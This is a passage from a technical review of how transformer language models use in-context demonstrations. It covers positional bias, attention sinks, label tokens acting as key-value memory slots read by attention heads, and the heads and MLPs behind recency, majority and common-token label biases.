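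The first factor counts the routes through the layers, which grow in number with distance, and the second is the penalty. Their product peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$, where $t$ is the depth and $m$ is the steepness of the penalty. With $m = 0.5$, the peak is about 15 tokens back at depth 10 and 46 tokens back at depth 30. Greater depth therefore moves the peak towards the start of the prompt, and a steeper penalty moves it towards the end. The resulting curve is a hump, not a U. In Herasimchyk and colleagues' theory, which includes residual connections, any encoding that favours recent tokens also moves influence towards the end.

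Rotary encodings have no built-in penalty for distance. Each pair of coordinates that they rotate contributes to the attention score in proportion to $\cos(\varphi + \theta x)$, where $x$ is the distance in tokens between query and key, $\theta$ is the pair's rotation per token, and $\varphi$ is the angle between query and key before rotation. If $\varphi$ is near zero, the cosine is largest at zero distance. At 0.1 radians per token, it falls to 0.54 after 10 tokens. At 0.0001 radians per token, it is still 0.995 after 1,000 tokens, so in an ordinary prompt it is nearly the same for the first demonstration as for the last. Training determines $\varphi$ and how much each pair contributes, which is why rotary encodings can favour nearby tokens in a trained model and make no difference in Chowdhury's untrained one.

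Pham and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the mask from those of the encodings by training 12-layer transformers from scratch on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained versions with and without the causal mask, using sinusoidal, rotary, learned or no positional encodings, and measured derivatives on strings of random words. The opening tokens had high derivatives only in models with the mask. Without the mask, the closing tokens had high derivatives under sinusoidal encodings but not under rotary or learned ones. Pham and colleagues conclude that the mask produces primacy and that recency comes from an interaction between the mask and the encoding.

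However, the comparison is flawed because all of these models were trained on next-token prediction, which a model without the mask can solve by copying the next token from its input. Such a model has little use for the start of the text, so it may show no primacy effect because its task is easier, rather than because it lacks the mask.

Wu and colleagues used a retrieval task that the mask doesn't make trivial or impossible. When they trained two-layer networks on data in which the relevant pair always came first or last, networks with sinusoidal or rotary positional encodings learned to favour both ends, with or without the mask. Networks with the mask but no positional encodings learned to favour only the start. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve with this training data, but not when the relevant pair could appear anywhere.

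So neither the mask nor the residual stream makes the U inevitable. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach the same conclusion mathematically for networks with arbitrary weights. The mask gives early tokens more routes to the output, and the residual stream can preserve an existing bias towards the end, but a U follows only under further conditions on the weights and the data. Chowdhury's formula still holds for random weights, but a trained head can place its attention almost anywhere.

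U-shaped recall also occurs without attention. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports it in Falcon Mamba 7B, the attention-free model that Ok and Lee also tested. The dip in the middle was deeper when all the items to recall involved the same relation, so it depended on content as well as position.

### What attention sinks add

In Qwen-2.5-72B, Pham and colleagues found that the last token gave 80 to 90% of its attention to the first token through the first 40 of 80 layers. The share dropped to between 20 and 40% in the next 20 layers, then varied between 40 and 70%. They read the early plateau as support for Proposition 4.1, but an attention sink would look the same, and a sink need not carry any information about the first demonstration. In the foo/bar prompt, the first token's vector could encode "The", but the mask keeps it from encoding that the soup was cold.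 The last token's attention to itself rose to between 10 and 20% in the final layers, but that token is the end of the query, so this is not evidence about the last demonstration.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows that a sink can depend very little on content. In the smallest GPT-2, tokens in the second half of a 40-token text gave 56% of their attention to the first position, averaged over layers 4 to 11. This share stayed the same when the researchers blanked out the first token's embedding, but fell to 2% when they replaced the first position's encoding with the second's. The first-layer MLP turns the first positional encoding into a vector with a few very large entries, and through the key matrices these entries line up with a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query vector. Every position therefore attends strongly to the first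 one, whatever the text. Removing the constant cut the share to 25%. Other architectures have sinks without this constant, and some have them without any positional encodings, so they must produce them in another way.

Sinks still seem to matter for primacy. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, disabled them in models performing memory tasks. In free recall, where the model reproduces a whole list in any order, performance fell across the list but most for the first item, and the primacy effect disappeared. Performance held up in a running-span task, which depends only on recent items. Disrupting attention to any other position impaired free recall only locally. This suggests that the sink supports long-range retrieval in general, perhaps by taking up the attention of idle retrieval heads, and that the first item depends on it most.

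None of these experiments tests whether sinks make the first demonstration count for more. Repeating the 120 orders with the sink disabled would test this.

### Moving the whole block of demonstrations

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, left the order of the demonstrations alone and moved the whole block. They gave ten open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same five demonstrations in one of four places: the start or end of the system prompt (the general instructions that precede a chat), or the start or end of the user's message. In the last case the demonstrations come after the query. These are the average accuracies on MMLU:

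| Place of the demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 33.6% |
| Start of system prompt | 68.9% |
| End of system prompt | 69.5% |
| Start of user message | 68.7% |
| End of user message, after the query | 45.2% |

The first three places gave almost the same accuracy, with no statistically significant differences. Putting the block after the query lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. On MMLU, then, accuracy depends on whether the demonstrations come before or after the query. The causal mask explains this more directly than a primacy bias, which is how Cobbina and Zhou describe the overall pattern. When the demonstrations come last, the query's tokens can't attend to them, just as the answer options couldn't attend to the passage in Ok and Lee's experiment.

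Individual answers changed more than the averages suggest. On AG News, moving the block from its usual place at the start of the user's message changed up to 45.5% of Qwen-1.5B's answers. Answers also changed when the block moved but stayed before the query. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, moving the block from the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 and under 10% from the 70-billion-parameter one.

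Later positions sometimes worked better than the earliest one. Across the eight tasks, the largest Llama 3 model most often did best with the demonstrations at the start of the user's message, close to the query. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, it did better with them after the query.

Cobbina and Zhou offer two hypotheses, neither of which they tested. Causal masking may give early tokens too much influence, and instruction tuning may have adapted the models to demonstrations in fixed positions. If influence only declined from the start of the prompt, results for the three positions before the query should have differed more on MMLU. The tuning hypothesis fits the variation between models better. Cobbina and Zhou propose fine-tuning on prompts with demonstrations in random positions as a remedy, which would also test this hypothesis. If instruction tuning is the cause, the fine-tuning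 should remove most of the effect even though the causal mask remains.

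## Label tokens as the store from which the answer is read

The causal mask and positional bias can make one demonstration count for more than another, but they don't explain what information the model takes from each one. In classification, much of that information comes from the label tokens. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this happens in two stages. In the shallow layers, label tokens gather information from the text before them. In the deep layers, that information passes to the final token of the prompt, where the model uses it to answer.

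They worked mainly with GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The models classified sentiment, question type, news topic and emotion, usually from one demonstration per class. To find out which connections matter, the researchers computed a saliency score for the attention from position $i$ to position $j$ in layer $l$:

$$I_l(i,j) = \left|\sum_h A_{h,l}(i,j)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}(i,j)}\right|$$

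Here $A_{h,l}(i,j)$ is the attention weight in head $h$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on the task. If the weight is 0.4 and the derivative is −0.5, the head adds −0.2 to the sum, so removing the connection would raise the loss by about 0.2.

They averaged the scores over three groups of connections: from the text to the label tokens, from the label tokens to the final token, and all the others. In the shallow layers, connections into the label tokens scored high and connections out of them scored low. In the deep layers, connections from the label tokens to the final token scored highest.

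A saliency score is only an estimate, so the researchers also blocked attention directly. They stopped the label tokens from attending to anything before them, either in the first five layers or in the last five. Blocking the last five, or doing the same to random non-label words, made little difference, but blocking the first five changed the models' output substantially. In one AGNews example, GPT2-XL still gave "World" a higher probability than the other three topics, but its five most probable next tokens no longer included any topic. They included a line break, "The" and "Google" instead.

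The evidence for the deep layers is correlational. Wang and colleagues used the final token's attention to each label token to predict the model's answer, and scored the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC approached 0.8 in the deep layers. Both tests gave similar results in LLaMA-33B with the arbitrary labels A and B.

A compression experiment tested how much information the label tokens hold by keeping only their stored vectors and those of formatting such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". GPT-J's average accuracy fell only from 56.8% with the full demonstrations to 55.6%. Keeping the same words as plain text, without the vectors computed from the full demonstrations, reduced it to 40.8%. Other words also hold some of this information, since their vectors gave 52.3% in the best of twenty random selections. The label vectors failed without the formatting, because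 the model then assigned common words such as "the" a higher probability than any label.

### A key and a value at each label token

These experiments locate the information but don't show what form it takes. Gao and Gao give the fullest later account, for prompts like the foo/bar example in three base models: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They describe the residual stream at each label token as a slot in a memory. The slot's value records which label stands there, and its key records which class the preceding sentence belongs to. In the example prompt, the process runs as follows:

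1. At each label token, writer heads in the middle layers attend back to the sentence and add its class. The slot at the first bar then has "bar" as its value and "unpleasant" as its key.
2. At the last arrow, other heads encode the class of "I would happily go again".
3. Reader heads in the upper layers match this class against the keys and copy "foo" to the last arrow.
4. Later heads and MLPs turn the copied label into logits.

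If this is right, a reader head picks up the class through its key matrix and the label through its value matrix, so patching keys and values separately can test the account. Gao and Gao ran two experiments. In the first, they exchanged foo and bar throughout the prompt and left the sentences alone. In the second, they left the labels alone and replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class. They then patched the keys or values of the eight sharpest readers at the label tokens from the changed prompt into the original one. These are the changes in Qwen3-4B's margin, in nats:

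| Change to the prompt | Whole effect | Eight readers' keys | Eight readers' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence replaced | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The effect of exchanging the labels passes through the values, while the keys have the opposite effect. The effect of replacing a sentence passes through the keys. Eight readers carry only part of each effect, but patching the label tokens across layers 21 to 29 recovers most of it. The values there carried 86% of the effect of the label exchange, and a patch at the same tokens and layers carried −2.35 of the −2.87 nats for the replaced sentence. Gao and Gao attribute the second figure to the keys alone in their text, but their table lists keys and values together, so the eight-reader comparison is clearer evidence for the role of the keys.

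They also replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length. The margin changed by only 0.08 nats on average, with an interval that included zero. The slot may record other information about its sentence, but little beyond the class seems to affect the answer.

The evidence for the writer heads is more diffuse. The top twenty, in layers 10 to 23, together carry 64% to 92% of the effect, but none carries more than 5%. Removing six of the leading writers did no more harm than removing six random heads from the same layers. Gao and Gao ran a more convincing test by adding the key by hand. The models could not learn from demonstrations to sort words by rules such as parity, and no layer had a linear representation of those classes at the arrow that Gao and Gao could find. When they wrote a class direction into both the matching slots and the query of a parity prompt, accuracy rose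 from 50% to 71%. Writing it into only the slots or only the query had little effect. So the rest of the mechanism can use a key once it is present, and what a model can learn from a prompt may depend on which classes it already represents.

On the query side, two heads in Qwen account for 40% of the effect of replacing the query with one of the other class. Their output is nearly orthogonal to the direction of the keys (cosine 0.07). The readers' query and key matrices therefore have to make the two vectors comparable, since they are not copies of each other.

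Gao and Gao count about ninety reader heads in Qwen and argue that the model needs many to produce the answer because no single head writes strongly enough. Patching the outputs of twenty of them reproduced about 60% of the effect of changing a demonstration's class. Patching the twenty strongest reproduced about half of the effect in Llama and all of it in SmolLM3.

### How much attention the matching labels receive

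Suppose a prompt has $N$ slots, of which $k$ match the query's class. For a given reader, a matching slot has the attention score $L$, measured relative to a score of zero for the other slots, so its weight is $e^L$ and theirs is 1. The attention sink and all the remaining tokens have a combined weight of $R$. The share of the reader's attention that goes to the matching slots is then

$$\frac{k\,e^{L}}{k\,e^{L} + (N - k) + R}$$

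Suppose a prompt has 12 demonstrations, 6 of them matching, the reader has $L = 1.5$, and $R$ is 10. Each matching slot has a weight of $e^{1.5}$, or 4.48, so the six total 26.9. The other six slots have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 6. The matching slots therefore receive 26.9/(26.9 + 6 + 10), or 63% of the attention, and the other slots receive 14%, so this head draws on the correct label about 4.5 times as much as on the wrong one.

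The formula restates the softmax algebraically, but adds the empirical claim that each head has constants that stay the same when the prompt changes. Gao and Gao fitted these constants on 12-demonstration prompts with two, three, four or six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. With the same constants, it also predicted the shares in held-out prompts with one demonstration per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

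The formula failed on prompts with 18 demonstrations. Gao and Gao had set a median error of 0.07 as the limit for success, and the errors were 0.15 and 0.13. For more than 90% of the heads, the formula predicted too much attention to the matching slots. Each head's attention to the sink was nearly constant, and so was its total attention to matching slots. For one Qwen reader, that total was 18% with six matching slots and 19% with nine. Extra demonstrations therefore divide a nearly fixed total into smaller shares. This could help explain why order effects in classification shrink as demonstrations accumulate, since moving one demonstration then moves a smaller share of the attention, but Gao and Gao did not test that.

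The formula may also explain why the balance of classes matters. If nine demonstrations in the example above belonged to one class and three to the other, the head would give the correct label 13 times as much attention as the wrong one for a query from the larger class, but only 1.5 times as much for a query from the smaller class. Too many examples of one label could therefore weaken retrieval of the other, even if every head matched classes correctly. This is an extrapolation, because Gao and Gao fitted the formula on balanced prompts.

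### A repeated label opens the read

Most text contains no demonstrations, so a model that always copied an earlier label would often be wrong. Gao and Gao found a signal that limits this copying. The signal, which they call a gate, depends on whether any label has appeared more than once.

Gao and Gao compared four-demonstration prompts that differed only in the last two labels. In one version, foo and bar each appear twice. In the other, the last two labels are new words, so all four are different. At the last arrow, one direction in Qwen's residual stream separates the two versions. The signal starts with sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9, which attend from a label token to earlier copies of the same token. Heads in layers 20 to 23 then average over the slots and carry the result to the last arrow. Removing the sixteen early heads roughly halved the difference between the two versions, and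 they don't know what produces the rest.

The gate works mainly by lowering the sink's score relative to that of the matching slots. Adding the gate direction to prompts without a repeated label reduced this relative score by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats in three readers. A random direction of the same size changed it by at most 0.2 nats.

The attention formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reader has four slots, two of them matching with $L = 1.5$, and the sink has a weight of 100. The sink takes 90% of the attention and the matching slots take 8%. Lowering the sink's score by 3.65 nats reduces its weight to 2.6 and its share to 19%, while the matching slots' share rises to 66%. The starting weights are invented, but the sink's shares are close to those measured in the reader with the 3.65-nat change, which gave the sink 91% of its attention when all four labels were different and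 21% when labels repeated.

Retrieval therefore depends on the make-up of the prompt as well as the amount of evidence in it. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two per class, and 96% with six. The first figure is low because the model often produces no label. In the four-demonstration prompts without a repeat, Qwen gave a label only 10% of the time.

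More demonstrations also give the model more evidence, so these percentages alone don't establish a gate. The matched prompts don't fully isolate repetition either, because giving every demonstration its own label also gives each class two different labels. The model can retrieve a label that appears only once as long as other labels in the prompt repeat, which is a better sign that repetition matters.

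The gate's path to the answer is only partly clear. Removing its direction from the queries of twenty readers reversed a quarter to a third of its effect on Qwen's margin, so much of its influence may reach the answer by other routes. The gate is also weaker in Llama, which still gave a label on 67% of the prompts without a repeat. In SmolLM3, removing the heads that detect repeats raised the margin instead of lowering it, and Gao and Gao think those heads also carry other information. In models they trained from scratch, a gate formed only when the training data penalised copying labels that did not repeat.

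### Where order can enter

The attention formula counts each matching slot equally, so it gives the same result for any order of the demonstrations. Order can change the answer only if slots differ by position or if their contents depend on what came before.

Gao and Gao found that the heads that read the label tokens attend more to those in later positions, although brake heads counteract this. Shuffling the twelve demonstrations left the average margin unchanged, but it changed the margin on half of the prompts by more than a nat.

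Bakalova and colleagues showed that, at the writing step, later demonstrations in Gemma-2 2B take in information from earlier ones. They did not test whether this alters the kind of key Gao and Gao describe. If the key contains only the class, swapping two sentences with the same class and label should make little difference, while swapping a foo demonstration with a bar demonstration changes which label comes last. The small effect of same-class replacements supports this prediction, but it is an average, so shifts in opposite directions on individual prompts could cancel out.

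In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) placed the same sentence after different numbers of demonstrations and recorded its vector at the token just before the label, such as the colon in "Label:". In layer 24 of Llama 3 70B, vectors were more alike when their positions were closer together, even if they came from different sentences. They hypothesize that this similarity contributes to recency bias because label tokens near the query match it better and so receive more attention.

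Order could also affect the answer through the first word of the prompt, though this route is less obvious. Qwen and SmolLM3 add no start marker, so the first word serves as the attention sink, and moving another demonstration to the front can change that word. When Gao and Gao replaced the value vector there with one from another prompt, the margin fell by 1.50 nats. Setting the value to zero in the reader layers lowered the margin by 0.33 nats when no label repeated and by almost nothing when labels did. Reordering could therefore change what the readers copy when they find no match, though probably with little effect once the gate is open. Llama has a start marker in this position, so its first-position vector stays the same in every order.

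The gate should depend much less on order. Reordering the demonstrations changes which slots mark a repeat but not how many do, since a label that occurs three times always produces two repeats. The heads that pool this signal also attend almost evenly to all the slots. This prediction follows from the mechanism Gao and Gao describe, but they did not report how the gate responds to shuffling.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that uneven attention to the label tokens can reduce accuracy considerably. They used four extra labelled examples per class to train a multiplier for each head's attention to each label token, without changing GPT2-XL's weights. Average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 68.6%, and accuracy on SST-2 from 61.3% to 90.1%. Much of the information needed for a better answer must therefore have been available already. But each class had only one demonstration in the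 prompt, so the multipliers could have corrected a preference for a position, a label word, or both.

### Where format can enter

Gao and Gao's prompts all use the same format (a sentence, an arrow and a label), so they provide no direct evidence about its effect. Other studies suggest that format matters in two places.

The token before the label may help to collect the sentence's meaning. Cho and colleagues compared Llama 3's vectors with those of a separate model built to represent whole sentences. The token just before the label gave the closest match, rather than the label itself. They propose that the label token then takes the sentence's meaning from that earlier token. A new separator would change which token collects the meaning.

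Their attention cuts only partly support this account. In Llama 3 8B with four demonstrations, blocking the path from the demonstration text to the colon lowered accuracy by 30.6 points. Leaving out the demonstrations lowered it by only 17.9 points, so the block must have done damage beyond removing their information. Blocking the path from the colon to the label lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, which suggests that the information can also reach the label token by other routes. In Gemma-2 2B, Bakalova and colleagues found that a direct path from the sentence to the label was largely enough.

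Format also affects what the last token can read. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, processed the demonstrations normally but then let the query attend to only some of their tokens. The label tokens always remained visible. They compared the effect of adding the template, such as "Article:" and "Answer:", with that of adding the content words. The entries are changes in average accuracy over six classification tasks, in percentage points, relative to a prompt without demonstrations:

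| Model | Labels and content words | Labels and template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +1.9 | +31.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | −14.1 | +18.1 |
| Mistral 7B | −10.0 | +19.7 |

Label tokens alone evidently aren't enough for the model to answer correctly. With only labels and content words visible, Llama 2 7B scored 0.9% on AGNews, where guessing among the four topics would give about 25%, so it must usually have produced something other than a topic. The template may therefore mainly indicate that a label should come next, as in Wang and colleagues' compression experiment, and the low score doesn't show that template tokens store the mapping from sentences to labels.

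Bakalova and colleagues seem to contradict this, because cutting the paths through the separators in and between demonstrations did little harm on their five tasks. But the two methods remove different things. Bai and colleagues hid the template tokens from the query completely, while Bakalova and colleagues replaced the tokens' vectors with ones from prompts of random words in the same template, so the model could still detect a repeated layout. Together, the results suggest that separators matter more for signalling structure than for storing content. Ambiguous demonstrations are a partial exception, since cutting the separator paths lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% in the past-tense prompts with verbs like "put".

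Inconsistent capitals or spacing in the labels could also affect the gate by weakening the repeat signal. The heads that detect repeats respond to earlier copies of the same token, and "foo" and "FOO" are different tokens, even though a person would read them as the same label. This is an inference from the mechanism, but an experiment could easily check it.

### How far the account extends

Gao and Gao tested short sentences with labels that were mostly single tokens, and their main experiments used at most two classes. The prompts had up to twelve demonstrations, and the three models had 3 to 4 billion parameters. They also found readers and a gate in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They confirmed each set of heads on fresh prompts, which makes chance findings less likely. But the paper is a recent preprint, and the results still need to be replicated independently.

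Even in classification, the label tokens are not the only source of the answer. In Cho and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3 8B, removing the demonstrations lowered accuracy by 17.9 points, while blocking all attention from the query's final token to the label tokens lowered it by 10.2 points. The model must therefore have obtained some of the demonstrations' benefit through other tokens. When Gao and Gao used words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, nearly half of the margin followed the meanings of the words rather than the demonstrations, and this part largely bypassed the readers.

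The matching step may also be specific to classification. Bakalova and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2 2B attends more to demonstrations that resemble the query. They replaced the keys or queries used in the final token's attention to the label tokens with ones from other valid prompts for the same task. Accuracy hardly changed on any of the five tasks, with either three or ten demonstrations, so similarity to the query apparently mattered little.

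This need not contradict Gao and Gao, because the tasks require different things. In the foo/bar prompt, the correct answer already appears after a similar sentence, and the model can find it by matching classes. If the demonstrations give the capitals of France and Canada and the query is Japan, neither label is the answer. The model has to identify the task, which it can do from any valid demonstration, and then recall Tokyo from its weights.

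## Heads and MLPs that favour recent, frequent or familiar labels

Part of a model's preference for a label doesn't depend on the query. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three such biases, which Zhao and colleagues described in 2021. Majority-label bias favours the label that occurs most often in the prompt, recency bias favours the label of the last demonstrations, and common-token bias favours label words that are common in pretraining text. Reordering the demonstrations changes which label recency bias favours. Format changes that rename the labels alter the effect of common-token bias. Majority-label bias stays the same when the order changes, but it affects how easily the other two can change the answer.

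### Six heads for foo and six for bar

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, searched two older models, Llama-7B and GPT-J, for the heads that matter most in prompts with foo and bar labels. They zeroed the deep-layer heads one at a time and measured how much each head's output raised the log-probability of the predicted label. In each model, twelve heads stood out on both measures, six supporting foo and six supporting bar.

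Their headline result is that removing these heads cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. This sounds as if the twelve heads together contain most of the ability to classify, but they removed only six at a time, and the 24.4% covers only the cases where those six supported the correct label. The full results look different:

| Heads removed | Llama-7B, foo correct | Llama-7B, bar correct | GPT-J, foo correct | GPT-J, bar correct |
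|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 89.0% | 81.4% | 94.1% |
| Six foo heads | 0.0% | 99.2% | 10.6% | 99.9% |
| Six bar heads | 99.3% | 35.4% | 98.9% | 51.4% |

Without its foo heads, Llama-7B answers bar almost every time, so it would score about 50% on an even mix of the two labels. The two groups of heads push the answer in opposite directions, and the intact model's answer depends on the balance between them.

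To explain how these heads choose a label, Yu and Ananiadou used the logit lens to decode the vectors of one head in GPT2-large. In their prompt, "love" and "like" are labelled bar, "eight" and "two" are labelled foo, and the model has to label "one". The key at the label after "love" decoded to words such as "kisses" and "charms", the key at the label after "two" to "three" and "twelve", and the query at the end to "first" and "one". The value vectors decoded to variants of the labels themselves. Yu and Ananiadou concluded that the query and key matrices work like a two-tower model, a design common in search engines that encodes the query and each document separately, then ranks the documents by their similarity to the query. Here the label tokens take the place of documents, and those most similar to the query pass on the most label information. Gao and Gao later patched keys and values,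 and their results also supported the view that keys are matched against the query while values carry the label.

Yu and Ananiadou's main prompts aren't enough to establish that a head matches the query with similar sentences, because the last two demonstrations always have the correct label. A head that preferred late labels would look the same.

### Frequent labels collect more attention

The attention formula for reader heads implies that a label gets more total attention when it appears more often, sometimes enough to outweigh a better match. Suppose a prompt has one foo demonstration and three bar demonstrations, and the query belongs with foo. If a head gives the foo label a score of 1 and each bar label a score of 0, the foo label has a weight of $e^1$, or about 2.7, and the three bar labels have a combined weight of 3. The bar labels together therefore get slightly more attention,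 even though the foo label has the highest score.

Yu and Ananiadou tested this by deleting one of two foo demonstrations. Attention to foo fell in the foo heads, and attention to bar rose in the bar heads. The result fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because deleting one term from a softmax raises the share of every other term unless the remaining scores change.

They also tried to correct the bias by amplifying what the twelve heads take from the rarer label, in proportion to the imbalance. They measured how much accuracy changed when they deleted one demonstration from a balanced prompt. The correction reduced this change by 29.1% in Llama-7B and 14.9% in GPT-J, so most of the bias remained, although in GPT-J the change grew on one dataset, of financial news. The correction pushes towards the rarer label by design, so it would reduce the bias somewhat even if the bias arose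 in other components.

The total attention to matching labels also doesn't grow in proportion to their number. In Gao and Gao's prompts with twelve demonstrations, the heads that attended most sharply to matching labels gave them about 45% of their attention when there were two and 60 to 80% when there were six. In longer prompts, extra matches mostly split the same total among more labels. A label's share of the demonstrations therefore probably matters more than its count. *BiasICL* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that classify medical images. With the number of demonstrations held constant, the models predicted the positive label more often as its share rose, and the increase was almost linear. Heads that could not match images at all would divide their attention in exact proportion to each label's share, but the study did not examine attention.

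MLPs may also contribute to label bias. Gao and Gao describe the last MLPs in Qwen3-4B as a prior towards the most frequent label. When the query changes class, these MLPs offset 0.25 nats of a 1.33-nat swing in the margin. But the prompts used for this measurement contain each label equally often, so it doesn't show that the MLPs favour the more frequent label.

The bias seems to be weaker in more capable models. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) tested it on SST-2 with four demonstrations and found smaller effects in larger and instruction-tuned models.

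### Position enters the match

Yu and Ananiadou attribute recency bias to the positional encoding, which affects how well a query vector matches a key. To test this, they kept the same demonstrations and query but reversed the order of the demonstrations, putting those with the correct label first. Attention to foo fell in the foo heads, and attention to bar rose in the bar heads. When they recalculated attention in these heads without the positional encoding, it moved from later labels to earlier ones, so the encoding favours late labels there.

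The two orders still produced different attention after this change, so some of the order effect must come from earlier layers, where the causal mask and the encodings shape the vectors these heads compare. Yu and Ananiadou also suspect the early layers but did not try to correct them.

Removing the encoding from the twelve heads reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across four orders by only 23.4% in Llama-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J. The standard deviation of attention in these heads fell by about 40% in both models, so a large part of the variation in accuracy must have other sources.

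The remaining 83% can't all be counted as evidence for the early layers, because the correction was limited. It covered only twelve heads. Gao and Gao count about ninety readers in Qwen3-4B, and any other readers in these two models kept their positional preference. Yu and Ananiadou also compare their method to a shortcut from the twelve heads to the final vector, which suggests that the layers in between still used the uncorrected outputs. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of how much recency bias comes from the query-key match, and a fuller correction could remove much more.

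A general tendency of deep layers to favour recent tokens may add to the effect. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found that recency bias increases with depth in every model it tested, until nearly all the influence in the final layer comes from the immediately preceding token. It tested ordinary text, where the nearest word is often the best guide to the next one, so the result doesn't show how strongly a head prefers one label token to another that appeared several lines earlier.

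Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, give a clearer example of a recency head in Llama-2 7B. Their prompts had one positive and one negative film review as demonstrations, followed by one of 40 queries. Head 29 of layer 16 attended more to the last demonstration's label, whatever the query's sentiment and whichever review came last. Its output also favoured that label.

Head 19 in the same layer gave the two labels nearly equal attention on average, but for 35 of the 40 queries it gave more to the correct one. If each query were a coin toss, a head would get 35 or more right less than once in a million tries, so luck is unlikely to explain the result even for the best of the model's 1,024 heads. Matching and recency can evidently occur in separate heads, although in Gao and Gao's models the readers that match classes also favour late labels.

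### MLP vectors that favour a word

Common-token bias needs no demonstrations, so Zhou and colleagues looked for it in the MLPs. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

Training fixes each $v_i$, while its coefficient $m_i$ depends on the input $x$. The logit lens shows which words a given $v_i$ would make more likely. If a vector favours "positive" and its coefficient is about the same for every review, the vector raises the probability of "positive" whatever the review contains.

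Zhou and colleagues collected the vectors whose top ten tokens include a label word and summed their logits for each label. The total was higher for "positive" than for "negative", and the gap was larger between "good" and "bad". "Satisfied" had a lower total than "disappointed". On SST-2 without demonstrations, the model more often predicted the label with the higher total in each pair.

The result rests on only three pairs of words, and the totals leave out the coefficients, so a vector that is almost never active counts as much as one that is active in every prompt. The method also leaves out attention heads, because Zhou and colleagues assume that a preference independent of context belongs in the MLPs. The result makes MLPs a likely source of the bias but does not rule out others.

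Preferring a familiar word is different from knowing what it means. When Gao and Gao used words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, removing most of the MLPs lowered the margin by 3.8 nats, compared with 1.1 nats for arbitrary labels. Much of that loss probably comes from weakening the link between a sentence about food and the word "food". That link depends on the query, whereas common-token bias would favour "food" whether the sentence was about food or animals.

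Different biases can also reinforce each other. In multiple-choice questions without demonstrations, Zhou and colleagues found MLP vectors that favour the letter A and an attention head that favours whichever option comes first. Option A usually comes first, so both push the model towards it.

### What masking the biased components changes

UniBias is also a method for finding such components and switching them off. It flags an MLP vector or an attention head that meets three criteria:

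- Its output raises the logits of the label words, which shows that it is relevant to the answer.
- It favours some labels over others.
- Its contribution hardly varies from one query to the next.

For an MLP vector, the third criterion uses the standard deviation of the coefficient $m_i$ divided by its mean. Coefficients of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 on three reviews give 0.04, while 0.2, 2.0 and 3.8 give 0.73. The first vector adds almost the same thing each time, so its contribution can't depend much on the review. The criterion also identifies recency heads, because within a fixed prompt the last label is the same for every query.

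Zhou and colleagues set the thresholds with about 20 labelled examples per class, choosing the combination that gave the labels the most equal average logits. They then tested Llama-2 7B on twelve datasets with one demonstration per class. TREC, in the last column, sorts questions into six types:

| Method | Average of 12 datasets | SST-2 | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 67.1% | 87.2% | 72.9% |
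| MLP vectors masked | 68.4% | 94.2% | 73.0% |
| Attention heads masked | 69.7% | 94.2% | 80.7% |
| Both masked | 70.5% | 94.5% | 80.8% |
| Domain-context calibration | 68.7% | 94.2% | 77.2% |

Masking also made the results steadier. Over five sets of demonstrations, the standard deviation on SST-2 fell from 6.0 points to 0.6. Changing the choice of demonstrations, their order or the format made accuracy vary by 8 to 26 points without masking, and by less than 4 with it. Some of the formats also used different label words, such as "good" and "bad" instead of "positive" and "negative", so the format test combined the effects of layout and common-token bias.

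These gains don't show that the masked components caused the instability. On SST-2, masking either the MLP vectors or the heads gives nearly the whole improvement. If each group were a separate source of error, masking both should have helped more than masking one. It seems more likely that either mask is enough to rebalance the two labels, which is what the threshold search selects for. Domain-context calibration does almost as well on this dataset by adjusting the label probabilities after the model has computed them. Much of the instability in these short prompts must therefore be a general shift towards one label, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that bad orders usually make a model predict one label too often.

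A second experiment gives better evidence that some heads favour certain labels across many prompts. Zhou and colleagues masked the same eight heads, including head 29 of layer 16, on six tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.0%, close to the 74.8% they got with masks fitted to each task.

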